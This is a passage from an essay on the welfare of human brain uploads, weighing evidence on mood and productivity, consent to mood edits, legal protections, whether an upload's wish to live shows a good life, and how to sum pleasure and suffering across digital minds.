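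In another experiment, 74 students had ten minutes to help themselves to chocolate, fruit and drinks, while 74 others sat for ten minutes with nothing. The snacks cost about two dollars per student and raised output by almost 20%. This is less convincing evidence about mood than the comedy experiment, because people may also work better when they aren't hungry or thirsty. But laughter might wake people up as well as make them happier.

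In the fourth experiment, students who had been through a bereavement or a serious illness in the family were less happy and less productive, and the effect lasted about two years. The researchers could not assign these events at random, and grief can disturb sleep and concentration in ways that an edit to mood alone would not.

### Selling broadband in the rain

Ten minutes of arithmetic is very different from a job. Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, studied people who sold broadband, phone and television contracts at British Telecom's 11 sales call centres. Every Thursday for six months, the workers received an email asking how happy they had felt that week, and answered by clicking one of five faces. The company supplied their sales records. Of the 1,793 workers, 1,438 answered at least once, and the main analysis covers 1,157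 of them.

A worker sold about 3.5% more in weeks when they picked a face one step happier. But this doesn't show how much happiness increased sales, because selling a lot may cheer people up, and a busy week may bring both more sales and more misery. Workers' happiness was nearly 0.2 of a step lower in weeks when they answered twice as many calls.

To isolate the effect of mood, the researchers used the weather. The company sent calls from all over the country to whichever centre could take them, so rain outside one centre should not have affected what its callers wanted to buy. It could still lower the mood of the people answering. Each extra report of rain, fog or snow during a week reduced workers' happiness by about 0.025 of a face and their sales by about 0.6%. If the weather affected sales only by changing workers' moods, the effect of a whole face is

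0.6% / 0.025 = 24%

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 45%, so the effect could be modest or very large. The assumption about the weather may also be wrong. A dark, wet morning could make people sleepy as well as unhappy, and sleepiness would then account for some of the lost sales.

For the version in the journal Management Science, the team also accounted for how much of the weather workers could see from inside. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) puts the resulting estimate at about 12% more sales for each point of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. (If five faces cover the same range, each step is worth 2.5 points, and the earlier estimate comes to roughly 10% a point.) The effect was close to 20% for harder tasks, such as negotiating or selling bundles of products, and smaller for taking orders. Happier workers sold more mostly by turning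 more of their calls into sales. The researchers found no sign that they came to work more often or took fewer breaks.

An owner who believed these results would make his uploaded sales staff happier. He would also want to remove the misery that busy weeks cause, and could then give them more calls. The uploads might feel better than today's call-centre workers but have much less time to themselves.

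### Gloomy proofreaders

Happier staff would not benefit every call centre. Bellet and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Coviello and others of American call-centre workers, most of whom did not sell anything. Workers in a better mood took fewer calls an hour and spent longer on each one. They may have been more patient, which may have helped callers, but a company that charged by the call would prefer its workers in a worse mood.

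Some psychologists have found that sadness makes people more accurate. In 2005 Justin Storbeck and Gerald Clore played sad or happy music to students and then showed them lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream". People often remember seeing a word like "sleep" that was not on the list. The sad students made this mistake less often than the happy ones. In 2009 Joseph Forgas and colleagues reported that shoppers in Sydney remembered more of the small objects displayed in a shop on rainy days, when they were in a worse mood, than on sunny days.

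Both studies tested memory over a short time, and neither shows that gloomy people do better work over a career. They were also about sadness, whereas Bostrom mentions anxiety. An anxious proofreader may check each figure twice, but worrying can also distract her from the checking.

Suppose gloom does make people more careful, and that a cheerful copy of Ines translates 110 pages a week with 22 mistakes, while a gloomy copy translates 100 pages with 10. The cheerful copy produces 10 more pages but makes 12 more mistakes, so her owner will prefer her if a mistake costs him less than 10/12, or about 0.83, of what he earns from a page. He would choose cheerfulness for hotel brochures, where mistakes may cost almost nothing, and gloom for a drug's dosage instructions, where a mistake could cost far more than a page earns.

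The owner could give his uploads different moods for different tasks. Cheerful copies could draft the translations and talk to clients, and gloomy ones could check the drafts. If checking took as long as drafting, half of the copies would spend their lives gloomy. He might do this even if a study found that cheerful workers were more productive on average. He could also make every copy cheerful in the morning and gloomy in the afternoon, even if nothing had happened to make them sad.

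### Beyond the moods people have had

These results can't reliably predict what would happen if Ines's owner raised her mood by six points. At 12% more output for each point, her output would nearly double, since 1.12⁶ is about 1.97. But output might rise with mood only up to seven or eight and then fall, as it would if very happy uploads stopped caring about mistakes. A study of people whose moods were mostly below that level could miss the fall.

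The British Telecom workers chose the unhappiest face more often than any other, and their average was 2.6 out of 5. Going from the worst week of weather to the best would have raised the average worker's mood by only about a quarter of a face. The figure of 24% for a whole face is scaled up from these small changes, many of them among people who were already miserable. It may be evidence that miserable workers lose their owner money, but it doesn't show whether making them blissful would earn him more.

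The comedy experiment has a different limitation. It gave students a pleasant surprise and tested them straight afterwards, so the rise in their mood may have helped them more than the level it reached. If so, raising an upload's baseline mood would do little for her output after she got used to it, even if she went on feeling better. Her owner would get more out of her by cheering her up at the start of every shift, and might even lower her mood beforehand to make the rise larger.

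An owner might also separate things that usually go together in people. A student who has just been laughing probably feels better and has more energy and more interest in the next task. An owner wants the energy and interest, and if he could increase them directly, he wouldn't have to consider how the upload felt. Berridge's rats, which pursued food more eagerly without liking it more, suggest that drive and pleasure are at least partly separable.

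If uploads' moods had no effect on their productivity, an owner would have no commercial reason to make them either happy or miserable. A mild preference for happy workers, or a small fine for keeping unhappy ones, could then lead him to make them happy. But if pleasure used even a little extra computing power, a competitive owner might remove it. Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might eventually disappear, because an advanced machine might work better with an explicit statement of its goals than with rewards it can feel.

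### Who can refuse an edit

So far we have assumed, as Bostrom did, that owners choose their uploads' moods. Whether they could depends on the law, under which an upload might own herself, owe money to the people who paid for her hardware, or be somebody's property.

Suppose Ines legally owns herself, including her code and every saved state. Only she can approve an edit. Her employer can ask for one, offer her more money for it, or hire somebody else if she refuses.

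Copying complicates even this. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and former computational neuroscientist then at Oxford, asks whether a contract would apply to both copies if one of the parties is copied. If Ines agrees on Monday that her employer may edit her mood on Friday, then makes a million copies of herself on Wednesday, her one signature might let the employer edit them all. The law could instead require the employer to get each copy's consent before the edit, since afterwards she would be delighted with her work and would probably say yes.

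If a copy exists for only three hours and needs ten minutes to consider the question, the employer loses more than 5% of her working life by asking. He might argue that he could ask 100 copies and assume the rest would agree. That would usually be right for copies made from the same state a moment earlier, but the few who had changed their minds couldn't opt out.

An upload in debt also has the right to refuse an edit, but may not be able to afford to. A copy of Ines who borrowed the price of her hardware might earn $12 a day, spend $10 on computing power and repay $1.80, leaving her 20 cents. If other copies accept an edit that makes them more productive, and the price of translation falls until she earns only $11.70, she will be 10 cents short every day. Her lender might then offer to reduce the repayments if she accepts the edit too. She can still refuse, but if the lender can switch off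 her hardware when she falls behind, she may stop running.

A commenter in the *Superintelligence* reading group thought it would be easy in such an economy to find people who would agree to extensive changes to their minds. He expected that if they would otherwise starve, a promise not to leave them in terrible pain would probably be enough. Another participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion objected to comparing poor uploads with slaves, saying that most people in history were poor and had not lived like slaves.

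The objection is right that a poor upload is much freer than a slave if she can look for another employer, keep her savings and refuse an edit. But debt can take away her ability to refuse an edit without changing her legal status. A law could protect her by forbidding lenders to ask for edits, or by guaranteeing every upload enough computing power to keep running slowly, whatever she owes. With that guarantee, the copy who is 10 cents short could refuse the edit and run at a lower speed until she found better work.

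If an upload is property, her owner can refuse changes to her mind, but she can't. Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary upload called Emma. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her thoughts are incoherent at first, and it takes the equivalent of several million years of brain processing before her mind works even as well as a person's in a dream or psychosis. It takes about another million before she can think consistently. To make sure she isn't dangerous, the company confines and watches her and changes her goals.

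OpenMind changes Emma to protect people, not to get more work out of her, but it has the same power over her that Bostrom's investors would have. Bradley and Saad argue that such treatment could easily be deeply wrong, and that developers should delay creating such minds until they have dealt with the ethical problems. They don't rule out a decent way of making such minds safe, and they don't want developers to leave the minds with dangerous goals.

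Emma's history also makes consent harder than it would be for Ines. Ines can remember agreeing to the scan, and could have set conditions for what happened afterwards. The volunteers agreed to let OpenMind scan their brains, but none of them became Emma. Emma went through millions of years' worth of processing before she could understand a question about consent, and by then OpenMind had already shaped the mind she would use to answer it.

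An owner could even edit an upload until she was glad to belong to him. Bostrom notes that a population of constantly contented workers might still be deeply objectionable for other reasons, though moral theories disagree about which. Someone who thinks people should control their own minds would object to an owner making such an edit, but an upload who owned herself might still choose one.

A participant in the reading group proposed an arrangement between owning oneself and being owned. The law would treat all the copies of one person as a single citizen, with one vote and a guaranteed income, and let them govern themselves however they liked. If 900,000 copies of Ines wanted a mood edit and 100,000 didn't, the majority could impose it. Another participant objected that the proposal allowed a group to kill its members, and that anyone who can legally kill you can threaten you into almost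 anything. The first participant suggested letting copies leave once they had become different enough from the rest, with a yearly limit on how many could leave. That would protect a copy who opposed the edit only if she could leave before the majority edited away her desire to leave.

### Locks, exits and inspectors

Self-ownership also does little to protect an upload if the company that runs her hardware can change her code in secret. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risks of brain emulation depend heavily on whether computers can be kept secure. If they can, publishing the technology openly would probably make it safer, but if they can't, openness could be more dangerous. They were writing about the technology's safety in general, but an upload's control over her moods also depends on computer security. Someone who stole a copy of Ines could run her on his own machine and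 set her mood as he pleased, without the original knowing.

Bostrom also warned in 2004 that the more productive kinds of mind might rob the others gradually, by influencing governments to pass laws in their favour. Uploads who had the right to own themselves could lose it in the same way. For example, an employers' lobby might first win permission to edit uploads during working hours, and then get those hours extended.

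In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests a way out for uploads whose lives become worse than not existing. An upload with this protection could shut herself down without anyone's permission, so the runner on the treadmill would not have to wait 49 years.

Sandberg's account of death shows why the escape hatch might not be enough. He says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently stops a person's experience and identity. An upload's death need not be permanent, because someone can restore her from a backup, and she then loses only her experiences since the backup was made. If her owner keeps a backup, an upload who uses the escape hatch on Friday may find herself back at work on Monday with no memory of having left, and this could happen every week for years.

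To prevent this, Ines's right to stop would have to cover her saved states too. But if she could delete all of them, she might destroy a backup that another copy relied on. The law could let her forbid anyone from restarting her from a state saved after a certain date, or let her pause until specified conditions were met. For example, she might ask to stay switched off until nobody could edit her mood without her agreement.

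A right to leave could also help uploads who stay, but only if the owner loses something when one leaves. When a human worker quits, the company has to find and train a replacement. An owner who can replace an upload by starting another copy loses very little, so he has little reason to treat her better. He might also edit her to remove the wish to leave. A useful right to leave would therefore need a rule against edits that affect whether uploads use it, enforced by someone other than the owner.

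Bostrom thinks it would be very valuable for somebody to be able to intervene if things went badly. That person would first have to find out how the uploads felt. Sandberg says that to learn whether software can suffer, we may have to build a human upload and ask her whether she is conscious and in pain. This might work with an upload who controlled her own mind, but an owned upload's answer would be much less informative, because her owner could have edited what she says.

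If the law required owners to deposit an unedited copy of a worker before changing her, inspectors could compare the two. The unedited copy could look at how the edited worker spends her days and say whether she would have agreed to live like that. Bostrom's 2004 proposal to let a trusted copy reverse an upload's edits works similarly, except that the upload chooses the copy herself. In the workers' case, an outside body would have to hold the copy, since an owner would not appoint someone likely to overrule him.

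Human inspectors would be too slow. If they came once a month, an upload running 1,000 times faster than a human would live through about 82 years between visits. The inspectors would need to be fast uploads, like Ines's guardian, or programs that recorded every edit and stopped forbidden ones before they took effect. Whoever controlled those programs could set the moods of the whole population, so it might be safer to divide the job among several organizations and let uploads choose which to trust.

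Sandberg says we should assume that emulated people have feelings and rights, and treat them well, without waiting for proof that they can suffer. He recommends the same caution for emulated animals, including giving them virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems that produce pain. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy. In a journal article quoted by Live Science, he writes that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse.

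This approach gives some protection even to uploads who are legally property. Many countries let people own a horse but punish them for mistreating it, and a law could similarly forbid owners to set an upload's mood below neutral. Owners would lose little money by obeying if happy workers were more productive. They would lose more in jobs where gloom produced better work, so owners of those workers would have the strongest reason to evade the law. The law would also let owners make an upload as happy as they liked without asking her.

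Sandberg's painkillers, too, are a mood edit that someone else chooses. This is hard to object to when the patient is an emulated mouse, which cannot be asked. He also expects that faulty early scans might produce brain-damaged human uploads, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. Some might be unable to say what they wanted, and it would be cruel to leave them in distress for that reason. Doctors treat unconscious patients without their consent, but only until the patients can answer. Similarly, once an upload was well enough, the makers who had relieved her distress could ask whether she wanted to keep the edit.

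## Uploads that want to live: whether the wish shows a good life

An inspector who can't trust an owned upload's account of her feelings might instead ask her whether she wants to go on living. In a competitive economy, nearly every upload would probably say yes. Robin Hanson and his critics disagree about how strong that answer would be as evidence of a good life.

### Trillions of lives

Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of future technology, criticized Hanson's forecast in a LessWrong post. He described uploads that love life but are unhappy and die in huge numbers. A copy on a subsistence wage has no savings, so a bad month or competition from a better translator can kill her. Another LessWrong writer compared a recession in such an economy to a bad harvest among farmers who live close to famine.

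In the comments, Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think most humans and animals in history would have been better off never existing. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred their lives to be better, not more numerous. He also said he would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, men or any copy of himself if that prevented the upload future, so he was not just defending people like himself. When another participant pressed Hanson to compare his future with life now, he said it would mean "adding trillions of ems with lives worth living" to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, which sounded good to him.

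A life worth living is one that contains more good than bad for the person who lives it. A 2009 Econlib reply to Hanson notes that he cares about total rather than average welfare, so he would not regard a vast, poor population as a disaster. Even by that standard, trillions of extra lives are an improvement only if most of them are worth living.

Hanson expects ems to get used to the deaths. In *Ems Like Alters?*, he points out that people in poor cultures have accepted mass slavery and the killing of old people who could no longer work, and concludes, "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well." His examples may show that ems would accept mass deletion, but they also show that acceptance of a practice is weak evidence that it is good for its victims.

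### What surveys of the poor can show

Hanson often defends his view of ems by pointing to poor humans. *Hatin' On Farmers*, a post on his blog, criticises a writer who seemed to regard ordinary Romans as pathetic. Hanson accepts that they knew pain, hunger and sickness, but he thinks most of their lives were worth living, and adds, "Poor folk do smile." He had made the same argument in 2009 about poor people alive today, saying that they would be better off rich, but that it doesn't follow that they would be better off not existing. One reader objected that he was ignoring infant deaths, malnutrition and work that amounts to slavery.

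Smiles don't prove that someone's life is good, since people smile out of politeness and can laugh at a joke during a miserable week. We also can't ask the Romans how they felt. *From the Paleolithic to the Present*, a history of happiness, notes that experience sampling, which means asking people at random moments how they feel, is impossible with the dead.

Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) compares answers to the Gallup World Poll from 2006 to 2008 and finds that people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living. This is good evidence against a romantic view of poverty. But someone can be dissatisfied with her housing and wages and still be very glad she was born, and the poll's question about living standards doesn't measure that.

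In *The Price Of Glee In China* (2016), Scott Alexander discusses 15 years in which China grew much richer but its people did not report being happier. An analysis of five sets of survey data found that they had become less happy, and the poorest seem to have done worst. These findings support Hanson's argument if poverty matters less to happiness than most of us think, but if the surveys are missing something important, he can't rely on them when poor people say they are happy.

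Whether incomes are rising or falling may also matter. Brookings' *Happy Peasants and Miserable Millionaires* suggests that low happiness in some poor countries may come from falling or unstable incomes rather than low income itself. People in former communist countries, for example, became much less happy when their planned economies collapsed. Early uploads would live through a collapse in wages, and every copy of Ines would remember what translators used to earn. Employers might later prefer to copy people who had never been well paid.

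Ems would be poor, but Hanson expects them to be free of hunger and illness, which cause much of the misery of human poverty. That doesn't guarantee them the love and laughter he credits to the Romans, some of which presumably happened outside work.

The reply at Econlib gives a different reason for optimism. Our descendants will be poor only if they care more than we do about having children and spend their money on them, and anyone who wants a different life will be able to afford it. A person who could live comfortably and chooses a crowded, frugal life probably prefers it. This argument works for Hanson's contract lawyer, who had a job and possessions before she made any copies, but it is much weaker for a copy who starts out in debt for her hardware.

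### From wanting to live to living well

In the same May 2014 LessWrong exchange where mood edits came up, one participant said that an em's wish to live was some evidence, though imperfect, that its life was worth living. The participant thought it would be stronger evidence if ems wanted to run faster or have more copies of themselves.

A wish to run faster seems to be evidence of a good life, because a faster upload experiences more in each calendar year. If Ines dreaded her days, she might rather run slowly and have fewer of them before the price of translation recovered. But she might also want more speed to keep up with her friends. A wish for copies is ambiguous too, because Hanson's lawyer can only base her decision on how she expects a copy's life to turn out. If optimists agree to be copied more readily, most copies will come from people who overestimated how good the copy's life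 would be.

People's reasons for staying alive often have little to do with how good their lives are. In a comment on Armstrong's post, a 56-year-old translator of dull technical documents mentioned a sweet husband, a lovely cat and a coming holiday, and had no plans to die. But if someone proposed creating another person to live the same 56 years, the translator would ask, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" The translator also expected death to be very unpleasant. Another commenter knew several people who thought their own lives were not worth living but stayed alive to make the world better.

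A participant in the 2014 exchange described days that were about 95% miserable and 5% okay, yet seemed okay overall. Did wanting more of them mean valuing misery? Suppose the miserable hours averaged −1 on the scale from −5 to +5. The other hours lasted only a nineteenth as long, so they would have to average above +19 for the day to contain more pleasure than displeasure, which is impossible on that scale. A hedonist would therefore have to say the day was bad or "miserable" was an exaggeration. A desire theorist or a list theorist could call it a good day if something important happened in the other 5%.

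### Working out the odds

When an upload says it wants to live, we can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that its life is good. We divide the chance that an upload with a good life would say this by the chance that one with a bad life would, then multiply our starting odds by the result.

Suppose we start at even odds, and that 99% of uploads with good lives want to continue, compared with 30% of those with bad lives. (These numbers are invented.) If Ines wants to continue, the probability that her life is good is

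0.99 / (0.99 + 0.30) ≈ 77%

If selection or editing has raised the 30% to 95%, it is

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

In the second case, her wish is very weak evidence that her life is good. An inspector who began 80% sure that it was good would end up 81% sure, and one who began 20% sure would end up 21% sure.

| Ines's answer | Probability of a good life if 30% of those with bad lives want to continue | Probability of a good life if 95% do |
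|---|---|---|
| She wants to continue | 77% | 51% |
| She wants to stop | 1% | 17% |

In 2014 a participant objected that if the wish to live is evidence of a good life, something must also count as evidence against one, and that it was hard to imagine what. Once copying took off, the ems that wanted copies would multiply however miserable they were. A wish to stop partly answers this objection, because it is a bad sign in both cases (bottom row). But about 36% of uploads would want to stop in the first case and only 3% in the second, so an inspector would seldom hear that wish after selection.

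### How misery could survive selection

Uploads selected for wanting to live can still mostly have good lives. Imagine 1,000 uploads with good lives and 1,000 with bad ones, all free to stop. With the first set of numbers, 990 of the good lives and 300 of the bad ones continue. Everyone left wants to live, so the wish no longer shows who has a good life, but 77% of them do. If employers then copy all of them equally, the share stays at 77%.

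The share of good lives falls if employers copy miserable uploads that want to live more than happy ones, perhaps because the miserable ones accept lower pay. If copying multiplied the miserable ones by 3.3, from 300 to 990, only half of the lives would be good. An owner could get nearly the same result by giving the wish to live to most of the miserable uploads that lacked it. Then 950 miserable uploads would continue alongside the 990 happy ones.

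So the 2014 objection is right that selection could make the wish to live worthless as evidence that a particular upload has a good life. But showing that most uploads would be miserable also requires a reason why misery would help an upload be selected, or at least not hurt its chances much. Hanson predicts that selection would favour uploads who value a hard life, but that doesn't settle how they would feel.

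One reader of Hanson's blog argued that, over many generations, selection should make ems want whatever leads to more copies, such as hardware and energy. But once the population stops growing, the reader argued, each em is replaced by just one other on average, so most ems will fail to get what they want. Another reader replied that farmers raise pigs until one more would not be worth its cost, and yet all the pigs could be happy. The first reader answered that pigs don't decide how many descendants to have, so farming doesn't shape their desires in the same way.

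The argument about frustration is strongest for a desire theorist. For a hedonist, it matters how the failure feels. Many chess players badly want to be champion and never will be, but enjoy nearly every game.

### Asking at random moments

Experience sampling would avoid some of the problems with asking whether someone wants to live. An inspector could ask Ines 100 times in a month how she feels, and her answers would depend less on her fear of death or her hopes for a holiday than if she were asked whether she wants to live. If an owner had kept saved states of Ines, the inspector could also learn how she felt in the past by choosing some at random, restarting each for a minute, and asking.

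An upload's choices could also help show whether she enjoys her work. At random moments, the inspector could offer to pause Ines until the end of her shift and have another copy do the work. If she accepted every time, we would have reason to doubt she enjoys it, even if she wanted to live to be 1,000. If she always refused, she might be enjoying herself, or her employer might have chosen to copy her because she never leaves a job to anyone else.

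All these methods fail if an edit has changed an upload's answers but not her feelings. Archives can mislead because an owner might save an upload's state only in the mornings, when the upload is fresh. Restarting a saved state also creates someone who may not want to stop after a minute, and who may fear the inspector more than she feared her work.

Adding up the answers across a population would also be hard. Veenhoven (2009), in *Life is Getting Better*, judges societies by how long and how happily people live. A copy that exists for three hours would do badly by that standard even if it enjoyed every minute. If we instead treat all of Ines's copies as one long life, we may overlook the deaths that Armstrong minded.

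### Earlier copies and brain states

An unedited copy, the kind owners might have to deposit, could also judge the edited Ines's life, but she might condemn a good life just because it is strange to her. *Superintelligence 18* quotes Hanson advising people who are tempted to disown their descendants to look first at what those descendants enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of us. The earlier copy should do the same before judging Ines's life. She could also be too lenient, because if employers chose Ines for her willingness to put up with almost anything, every earlier copy of her would be just as willing.

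Researchers could also compare Ines's simulated brain activity at work with her brain activity during experiences she had before the scan. If it resembles her activity during dinners with friends and not during the week her father died, her work is probably pleasant. This would work best with an upload whose brain still works much as it did before the scan, because after a large edit the same activity might feel different to her. Even in an unedited brain, researchers might mistake activity that goes with wanting for activity that goes with liking.

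Any measure would also become less reliable once it mattered to owners. A participant in 2014 suspected that choosing a measure of quality-adjusted life years and trying to maximise it would produce "something that looked like pared-down ems". If the law required a certain pattern of brain activity, owners would look for the cheapest edit that produced it, whether or not the uploads felt any better.

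### Giving uploads the controls

Suppose an inspector picks 100 uploaded workers at random, pays for a year of their computing power, and lets them change their own moods and go wherever they like. If most immediately made themselves happier and never returned to their old jobs, we would have good reason to think their earlier lives had lacked something. This wouldn't prove that those lives had been bad, because people who are already happy may also choose to be happier.

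If most of them changed nothing and went back to work, that would be more encouraging than a wish to live, because they had turned down an easy way to feel better. But some might have refused because they wanted feelings they had not arranged, or because a higher mood would make them less productive when the year's money ran out. An owner could also have removed their interest in changing before they left. The inspector could check for this by offering the same year to copies saved before the owner made any edits. If those copies wanted to change and the workers didn't, she should suspect the owner, though the workers might have grown to like their lives.

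Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an upload with a good life is three times as likely as one with a bad life to pass each of three tests. If the tests are independent and we start from even odds, an upload that passes all three has about a 96% chance of having a good life. But if a single edit by the owner would make the upload pass all three, the second and third tests add nothing, and the chance is only 75%. An inspector would do better to combine an upload's own reports with the choices of a copy that the owner has never been able to edit.

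## Minds made to feel more than humans can: the effect on total welfare

Even if inspectors could tell how good every upload's life was, they would still have to decide how to weigh the good lives against the bad ones. Mood edits could greatly change total welfare, because they might make good lives much better than any human life has been, and bad lives much worse.

In 1974 Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom think the name could offend beings who might exist one day, and call them super-beneficiaries instead. A super-beneficiary turns resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than a human. Even a mind whose life is only pleasant would qualify if it lived on a thousandth of a human's income.

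### Nine ways to get more wellbeing from a computer

Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. They note that enhanced or uploaded humans might share some of the benefits, but they don't sort the routes by who could take them. The table sorts them this way, based on what an upload is.

| Route | A human upload | A mind designed from scratch |
|---|---|---|
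| Fast, cheap copying | Yes, unedited | Yes |
| Low cost of living | Yes, unedited | Yes, perhaps lower still |
| Running faster | Yes, unedited | Yes |
| Spending more time in pleasant states | Yes, with a mood edit | Yes |
| Pleasures beyond the human range | Perhaps slightly beyond | Perhaps far beyond |
| Desires that are easy to satisfy | Only by giving up many she has | Yes |
| Stronger desires | Doubtful | Doubtful |
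| More knowledge, friendship and achievement | Partly | Yes |
| A more efficient size of mind | Hardly | Yes |

An upload could take the first three routes without changing how she feels. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that supports a human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. If running twice as fast takes twice as much hardware, running Ines at 100 times human speed takes about as much as running 100 copies of her at human speed, and the copies experience just as many hours in total. Running her faster therefore produces no more wellbeing from the same hardware than copying her does, but the hours all go to someone who already exists.

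Hunger limits how much humans enjoy food, boredom and tolerance weaken most other pleasures, and not everyone can have high status. An upload could loosen these limits without surgery, but a radical change might still destroy the person it was meant to help. A mind designed from the start to feel more avoids that risk because it doesn't replace an earlier person.

Going beyond the human range would be harder for an upload. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal or mating adds nearly as many. Shulman and Bostrom infer that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. They think engineers could build minds whose pleasures were as rewarding as the worst torments are bad. An upload would start with the human imbalance between pain and pleasure. Engineers could strengthen the signals in her simulated reward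 system, but neurons that behave like real ones have a maximum firing rate. Beyond that limit they would have to add new circuits, and each addition would make her more like a designed mind.

Giving minds stronger or more easily satisfied desires would matter only to people who think satisfied desires make a life go well. A mind could be designed to want only that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would never be disappointed. Some philosophers would not count satisfying that desire as a benefit, just as they would not count satisfying an obsessive wish to tally the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Making desires stronger is more puzzling, because a mind whose desires all doubled in strength would make exactly the same choices as before, so it is unclear what would have doubled.

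Shulman and Bostrom say it would be a surprising coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Much of the brain's cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as sighted people. A designer could leave that part out of a new mind. Ines could have hers removed, but she would probably miss it.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

Engineers who could create extraordinary pleasure could presumably create extraordinary pain too. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman imagined computers running stripped-down conscious software that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. He called this hedonium, and its painful counterpart dolorium. His default guess is that hedonium produces as much pleasure per joule as dolorium produces pain.

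His reason is that being aware of a feeling, remembering it and acting on it should take about as much computing whether the feeling is good or bad. Animals may have more to avoid than to seek, but this doesn't apply to hedonium, which doesn't have to survive or reproduce. If he is right, a future with moderately more hedonium than dolorium would contain more pleasure than pain. He thought even quite weak benevolence might bring this about, as might some people's wish to turn themselves into hedonium.

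The commenter Gwern objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states may be easier to produce than pleasant ones. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not copy that link. This is a good answer for designed minds but not for uploads, which are copies of evolved brains. But when Olds placed electrodes at random in rats' brains, the rats sought stimulation at more points than they avoided, so pain may not be easier to trigger even in an evolved brain.

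The philosopher Knutsson (2017) thinks the question may not make sense. We couldn't say whether a joule produces more "fearons" (units of fear) than "pridons" (units of pride) without knowing what one unit of each was. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a person can notice, but a machine that produced a huge number of barely noticeable differences might not seem to be suffering much. Shulman suggested using evidence such as the choices people make, but Knutsson asks how that evidence supports H = D.

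Choices could at least give us a unit for comparing one person's feelings. If Ines would accept an hour of agony in return for ten hours of delight, but not for nine, we could count the agony as ten times as strong as the delight. But a mood edit might change the rate she accepts, and she would probably give a very different rate during the agony.

Knutsson also points out that Shulman's argument concerns amounts of feeling, not intensity. H could equal D even if the worst pain were far more intense than the best pleasure, because hedonium might produce a large amount of mild pleasure. Intensity matters for an upload like Ines if the computer updates every simulated neuron at every step, because an hour of her life then uses about the same energy whether she is blissful or in agony. The amount of pleasure or pain she feels per joule therefore depends on how intense her feelings can get. If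 evolution made human pain stronger than human pleasure, someone could use the same energy to cause her more suffering than happiness, and H = D would be false for her until engineers had rebuilt much of her brain.

Knutsson notes that even for designed minds, dolorium might be easier to invent than hedonium, because Shulman's comparison leaves out how hard each would be to develop. But if Shulman is right and the two are also similarly hard to develop, the balance of pleasure and pain would depend mainly on who edits minds and what they want. A commenter called Hedonic Treader warned that pleasure and pain might increase together, because a rival could threaten to create pain in order to extort people who care about creating pleasure. A thief with a stolen copy of Ines, for example, could use such a threat against her friends. Another commenter asked whether threats of torture would really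 be more common than promises of pleasure.

### How many bad lives cancel the good ones

To add up a population's welfare, we have to set Knutsson's doubts aside and give each life a score. (These scores are for whole lives, unlike the scale from −5 to +5 for momentary feelings.) Say that well-off uploads score +1 and badly-off ones −10. If a fraction p of the population is badly off, the average score is

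(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

If a bad life counts ten times as much as a good one, total welfare is positive only if fewer than 1 in 11 minds are badly off. In general, if good lives score g and bad ones −b, the total is zero when the share of bad lives is p = g / (g + b).

| Good lives | Bad lives | Share of bad lives that brings the total to zero |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −10 | 1 in 11 |
| +5 | −10 | 1 in 3 |
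| +10 | −10 | 1 in 2 |
| +1 | −2 | 1 in 3 |
| +5 | −50 | 1 in 11 |

If edits raise the good lives to +5, total welfare stays positive as long as fewer than 1 in 3 lives are bad. But if other edits also make the bad lives five times worse, that limit falls back to 1 in 11.

If good lives are worth +1 each and bad ones −10, making the good lives five times better or the bad ones five times less bad would keep total welfare positive as long as fewer than 1 in 3 lives were bad. But the two changes help different people. In a population of 1,000 with 100 badly off, total welfare starts at −100. Improving the good lives raises it to 3,500 but leaves the 100 as miserable as before. Improving the bad lives helps those 100 but raises the total only to 700. If a government could make only one of these changes and wanted the highest total welfare, it would choose the first.

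Maximizing total welfare can also justify a terrible gamble. If everyone scores +1 and an edit would raise 74% of them to +5 but drop the other 26% to −10, the average would rise from 1 to 1.1, so anyone who cares only about the total should approve the edit.

### Refusing the sum

Many people would reject that edit because they think suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. One way to express this is to multiply the bad scores by some number before adding them to the good ones. If suffering counts ten times as much, a population of lives scored +5 or −10 has a positive total only if fewer than 1 in 21 lives are at −10.

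Others reject such sums, including Magnus Vinding, who argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics* that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. He thinks relieving someone's pain is urgent, but that nothing is wrong if a possible happy being never exists. If happiness could outweigh suffering, he argues, it would in theory be right to torture some people for the pleasure of others. He also finds it plausible that no experience can be better than being completely undisturbed. If he is right, an edit from +1 to +5 would only add pleasure to a life that already lacked nothing.

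Shulman wrote that great pleasures combined with great pains could be "satisfying on balance". Vinding asks who would be satisfied, since someone in unbearable pain may say that nothing could ever make up for it. This objection is especially strong for a population of copies, because one copy of Ines has the pain and another has the pleasure, so no one who has had both can say that the exchange was worth it.

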